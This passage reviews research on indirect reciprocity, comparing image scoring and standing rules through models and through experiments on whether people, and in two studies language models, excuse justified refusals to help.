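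People can also disagree about who deserves help without misreading anything. Panchanathan and Boyd considered a few Shunners entering a community that practices mutual aid but does not care who contributed to the public good. The Shunners refuse to help non-contributors and believe they are justified. Everyone else sees them refusing neighbors in good standing, and refuses to help them in turn. The Shunners lose most of the benefits of mutual aid, and a longer game makes it harder for them to become established.

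Standing can be unstable even when everyone agrees on reputations. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) examined 1,048,576 combinations of action rule and assessment rule in games where two players act simultaneously and reputations are public. When players make no execution errors and reputations are very rarely misassigned, all of the leading eight are stable in every prisoner's dilemma. In stag hunts, where each player does best by matching the other's choice, unconditional cooperators can invade four of the eight, including standing.

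The reason is that a justified refusal is worthwhile only if it leaves a player better off than helping would, and in a stag hunt with a cooperating partner it does not. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, while defecting against a cooperator gives 2. A player in bad standing cooperates to make amends. A partner in good standing who follows the standing strategy defects as punishment and gets 2. An unconditional cooperator in the same position gets 3 and also stays in good standing, because the rule never penalizes help.

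Peña and colleagues found that only one of the leading eight is stable in all the games they considered, which also include snowdrift games. Its action rule is the same as Sugden's, but its assessment rule, unlike his, gives a bad reputation to a person in good standing who helps someone in bad standing. The best reply to a defector in a snowdrift game is to cooperate, so punishment can survive there only if the rule penalizes such help.

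## Whether people excuse justified refusals: experiments from 2001 to 2026

Models can show which rules would last, but researchers need experiments to find out which rule people use. They have run two kinds. In one, people play a helping game for money and the researchers record whom they help. In the other, people read about someone who refused to help and rate that person. The results can differ because someone may consider a refusal fair and still prefer to spend money on a person who has never refused anyone.

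### Whom people help

The earliest evidence fitted both image scoring and standing. In 2000 Wedekind and Milinski had eight groups of ten Swiss students decide whether to give up 2 francs so that another student would receive 4. Milinski recalls in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* that in seven of the eight groups, the students who received money had higher average image scores than those who received none. Either rule could produce this preference for helpful people, because refusing a deserving person damages a reputation under standing too.

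Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, designed an experiment to distinguish image scoring from the standing strategy. They had 23 groups of seven play for 16 rounds, with one player in each group secretly instructed to refuse every time. Donors following either rule would refuse to help this player, so their refusals could not show which rule they were using. The test was how the group then treated those donors. Image scorers would hold the refusal against them, while people using the standing strategy would excuse it.

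The other players withheld help from these donors almost as often as image scoring predicted, and much more often than standing predicted. The donors seemed to expect this. They made up for refusing the planted player by refusing other people less often, which would have been pointless if they had trusted the group to excuse those refusals.

Milinski and colleagues suggested that standing demands too much memory. To judge one refusal, an observer may have to trace a chain of earlier ones, and missing just one can leave it unclear whether the refusal was justified. An image score of +15, by contrast, is still good if the observer has missed a few events.

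A simple failure of memory does not explain the result well, however. In 12 of the 23 groups, players received second-order as well as first-order information, yet they treated the donors much as the other 11 groups did. Milinski thinks the extra information made little difference because everyone had watched every interaction anyway. His later account relies more on habit than on memory in the laboratory. People miss many interactions outside the laboratory, so standing may have failed them too often in the past.

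Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, varied what donors knew. They had 192 students at Penn State University play 14 rounds, mostly alternating between donor and recipient and never meeting the same person twice. A donor could give up 25 cents in half of the sessions, or 75 cents in the other half, so that the recipient got $1.25. Some donors knew nothing about the recipient, and some knew what the recipient had last done as a donor. A third group also knew what the person the recipient had then helped or refused had last done.

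Students gave most when they had second-order information, at both costs, but the extra help went to people who had helped last time. Averaged over the two costs, donors with first-order information helped 60% of recipients who had helped last time and 39% of those who had refused. Donors with second-order information helped 80% and 35%. The table shows how often these donors helped each kind of recipient.

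| What the recipient last did as donor | Help received at low cost | Help received at high cost |
|---|---|---|
| Helped someone who had helped | 91% | 66% |
| Helped someone who had refused | 80% | 49% |
| Refused someone who had refused | 75% | 32% |
| Refused someone who had helped | 50% | 29% |

People who had refused a refuser did better than those who had refused a helper, but Bolton and colleagues could not rule out chance at either cost of helping. This may be why later authors read the experiment in opposite ways. Milinski calls its results similar to his own, while Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, count it as evidence that people do use second-order information.

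The percentages also allow a rough estimate of whether refusing paid. At the low cost, donors who refused a refuser lowered their own chance of getting help next time from 80% to 75%. With a benefit of $1.25, that is an expected loss of about 6 cents, against 25 cents saved. Refusing a helper lowered the chance from 91% to 50%, a loss of about 51 cents. Donors therefore had reason to help helpers and refuse refusers, as standing requires. At the high cost, refusing a helper lost about 47 cents and saved 75, so refusing paid whoever the recipient was. However, students who gave more often earned somewhat less overall in every version of the game.

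Bolton and colleagues mention that the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean excused people in a similar way. These traders hired agents overseas and wrote to one another about how honest and competent the agents were. They agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated one of them. If a known cheat later traded as a merchant, agents who cheated him did not count as cheats. Because the traders could rely on letters, they did not have to remember every agent's history.

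Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, let donors decide whether to see the context of a recipient's past decisions. They had 160 people play 100 rounds in anonymous groups of ten, where helping cost the donor 200 points and gave the recipient 250. Donors always saw the recipient's last three decisions. In 12 of the 16 groups, they could also pick one of those decisions and see what the recipient had known about the other person when making it. This information was free in six groups and cost 5 points in the other six.

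Donors mostly asked for the context of refusals, which made up 62.5% of requests when this information was free and 87.5% when it cost points. They asked most often when the recipient had a mixed record, so they seem to have used it to break ties. Donors who looked into a refusal usually helped if the recipient had refused an unhelpful person, but much less often if that person had been helpful. The context of an act of help affected donors' decisions less.

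But according to Tateishi and Imada's summary, about 40% of participants relied only on what the recipient had done. About 30% also used the context when it was free, but only about 10% did when it cost 5 points, a fortieth of the cost of helping. They also describe a 2009 experiment by Ule and colleagues, in which donors had to pay a little for context and image scorers outnumbered users of standing by about two to one.

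### Whether donors guard their own score

Leimar and Hammerstein predicted that self-interested donors would watch their own score and ignore the recipient's. Engelmann and Fischbacher, in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (2009), tested this by giving only half of the players a public reputation at any time. Eighty students in Zurich played 80 rounds in groups of 16. Helping took 6 points from the donor and gave the recipient 15. A player's score was the number of times they had helped in their last five turns as donor. Each player's score was visible to donors for one half of the game and hidden from them for the other half.

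When the recipient's score was public, donors helped 74% of the time if their own score was also public and 37% of the time if it was private. In all five sessions, the most profitable public score was 4, because a perfect record cost more than it earned. The most common public score was also 4, while the most common private score was 0. Players with public scores helped more when their score was below 4 than when it was above 4.

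Twenty of the 80 players never helped while their score was private but helped several times while it was public. Twelve of these, or 15% of all players, also showed no clear tendency to favor recipients with high scores, so they were the kind of player that Leimar and Hammerstein expected to invade. Average earnings were 1.23 times the session average in the wider group of players who helped at least twice as often when their score was public and did not discriminate between recipients. Players who discriminated but cared little about their own score earned 0.69 times the average.

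Donors with private scores in this experiment could not improve their reputation, yet they helped recipients with high scores more often than those with low scores, so self-interest does not fully explain the helping. Nearly half of all players clearly discriminated in this way. They were paying to reward helpful people, and the more calculating players profited from it. Players could not see why a recipient had refused to help, so they could not excuse justified refusals. Engelmann and Fischbacher suggest that discriminating players might survive if the reasons for refusals were known.

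### How people rate someone who refused

Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, asked participants to give opinions rather than money. They ran three experiments in Japan with 200 people each. In the first, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift. The worker either always covers for others or often skips work for selfish reasons. The second is about a neighbor who wants personal advice, and the third describes a giving game. Participants rated the person who helped or refused on a scale from 3 to 15, with 9 as the midpoint.

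The median rating for refusing a bad recipient was 9 in all three experiments. For refusing a good recipient it was 6, 6 and 8, and for helping a bad recipient it was 12, 12 and 11. The ratings for refusing a bad recipient had a single peak in the middle, whereas a mixture of image scorers who disapproved and users of standing who approved would have produced two peaks. In the restaurant experiment, half of these ratings lay between 9 and 11. Yamamoto and colleagues could not tell whether people were withholding judgment or didn't know what to think.

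The donors in that study had no prior reputation, so "neutral" could mean either that a justified refusal earns a middling reputation or that it changes nothing. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, gave each of the two people in the story a good reputation, a bad one or none. With two possible acts, this made 18 scenes, and they collected 1,850 responses to them. They sorted the ratings into good, neutral and bad, with the following results.

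| Donor's reputation before | After refusing a bad recipient | After refusing any other recipient | After helping anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Neutral | Good |
| Neutral | Neutral | Bad | Good |
| Bad | Bad | Bad | Neutral |

Within the limits of the scale, helping raised a reputation by one step and refusing lowered it by one step, except that refusing a bad recipient left it unchanged.

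The 2020 paper presents the neutral rating as a departure from theory, which supposedly requires people to approve of justified refusals. The 2025 results make that departure look much smaller. Sugden's rule and the rest of the leading eight require only that a good person who refuses to help a bad one stays good. People in the 2025 study judged refusals in line with Sugden's rule, except for the extra grade and the slower changes.

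The slower changes could be a weakness. Yamamoto and colleagues simulated a population that judges people this way and found that nearly everyone can end up cooperating, by helping people with good or neutral reputations and refusing those with bad ones. But every player in the simulation chose whom to help by the recipient's reputation alone. The exploit that Leimar and Hammerstein found in image scoring would also work here if a player refused whenever their own reputation was good and helped whenever it was neutral.

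Tateishi and Imada asked 604 people in Japan to rate donors in 16 scenarios on a scale from 0 to 100. Recipients had given either five times out of five (good) or not at all (bad). On average, participants rated donors who had refused a good recipient about 16 points lower than donors who had refused a bad one. Tateishi and Imada describe the ratings for refusing a bad recipient as roughly neutral, in line with the 2020 study. For donors who had helped, the recipient's reputation made a difference of only about 4 points.

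They had also divided participants into two groups by their taste in paintings. They expected participants to consider context mainly when judging members of their own group, since people with limited memory might save the effort for those they are likely to deal with. The prediction held to some extent for donors who helped. When donors refused, the recipient's reputation mattered about equally whichever group the donor belonged to.

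When asked whether they would donate to each donor themselves, the same participants were more willing to donate to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one, the reverse of their ratings. Tateishi and Imada speculate that people in Japan may dislike recipients who seem too generous. That could explain why participants favored donors who had refused good recipients, but not why they also preferred donors who had helped good recipients to donors who had helped bad ones. No money was at stake, and Tateishi and Imada recommend repeating the test with real payments.

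Two teams have tested language models on this question. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, had 21 models label donors good or bad: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 and R1, and several versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen. Most fell between image scoring and a rule that approves of refusing bad people, and newer, larger versions usually excused more refusals. A prompt that set maximizing cooperation as the goal moved Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 7B toward image scoring. A prompt to imagine being the donor made Phi-4 excuse more refusals but moved Qwen toward image scoring. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a game in which three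 players choose whether to contribute to a common pool. With a basic prompt, both models came close to image scoring. They approved of more refusals when told what the leading eight have in common, or when asked for a norm that resists free riding and told that refusing can be acceptable. The change was largest when both of the other players were bad.

### Why the results differ

The studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. Milinski and colleagues tested whether people penalize a justified refusal at all, Swakman and colleagues tested whether people penalize it less than an unjustified one, and both found that they do. These findings can both be true if people rank a justified refusal below helping but above refusing a deserving person, as in Bolton and colleagues' table and the 2020 ratings. This doesn't fully reconcile the studies, since Milinski's players penalized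 justified refusals almost as heavily as pure image scorers would have.

The effort of using context probably matters too. Milinski's players had to keep track of seven people while making their own decisions. Swakman's donors could look up one decision when they needed it, and readers of a scenario have the whole story in front of them. Tateishi and Imada consider this a plausible reason why their results differ from Milinski's, but they did not vary mental effort and so could not test it. The drop in Swakman's experiment from about 30% to 10% when context cost 5 points suggests that many people use context only when it is very easy to get.

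The scenarios also make the recipient's character unusually clear, whereas players in a game may wonder whether a person who refused had good reasons. This doubt cannot explain Milinski's result, because his planted players refused every time.

Finally, the three rating studies recruited people online in Japan, while Swakman and colleagues worked in the Netherlands and Bolton and colleagues in the United States. The 2025 paper says its findings may partly reflect Japanese values and recommends testing the same scenarios in other countries, particularly Western ones.
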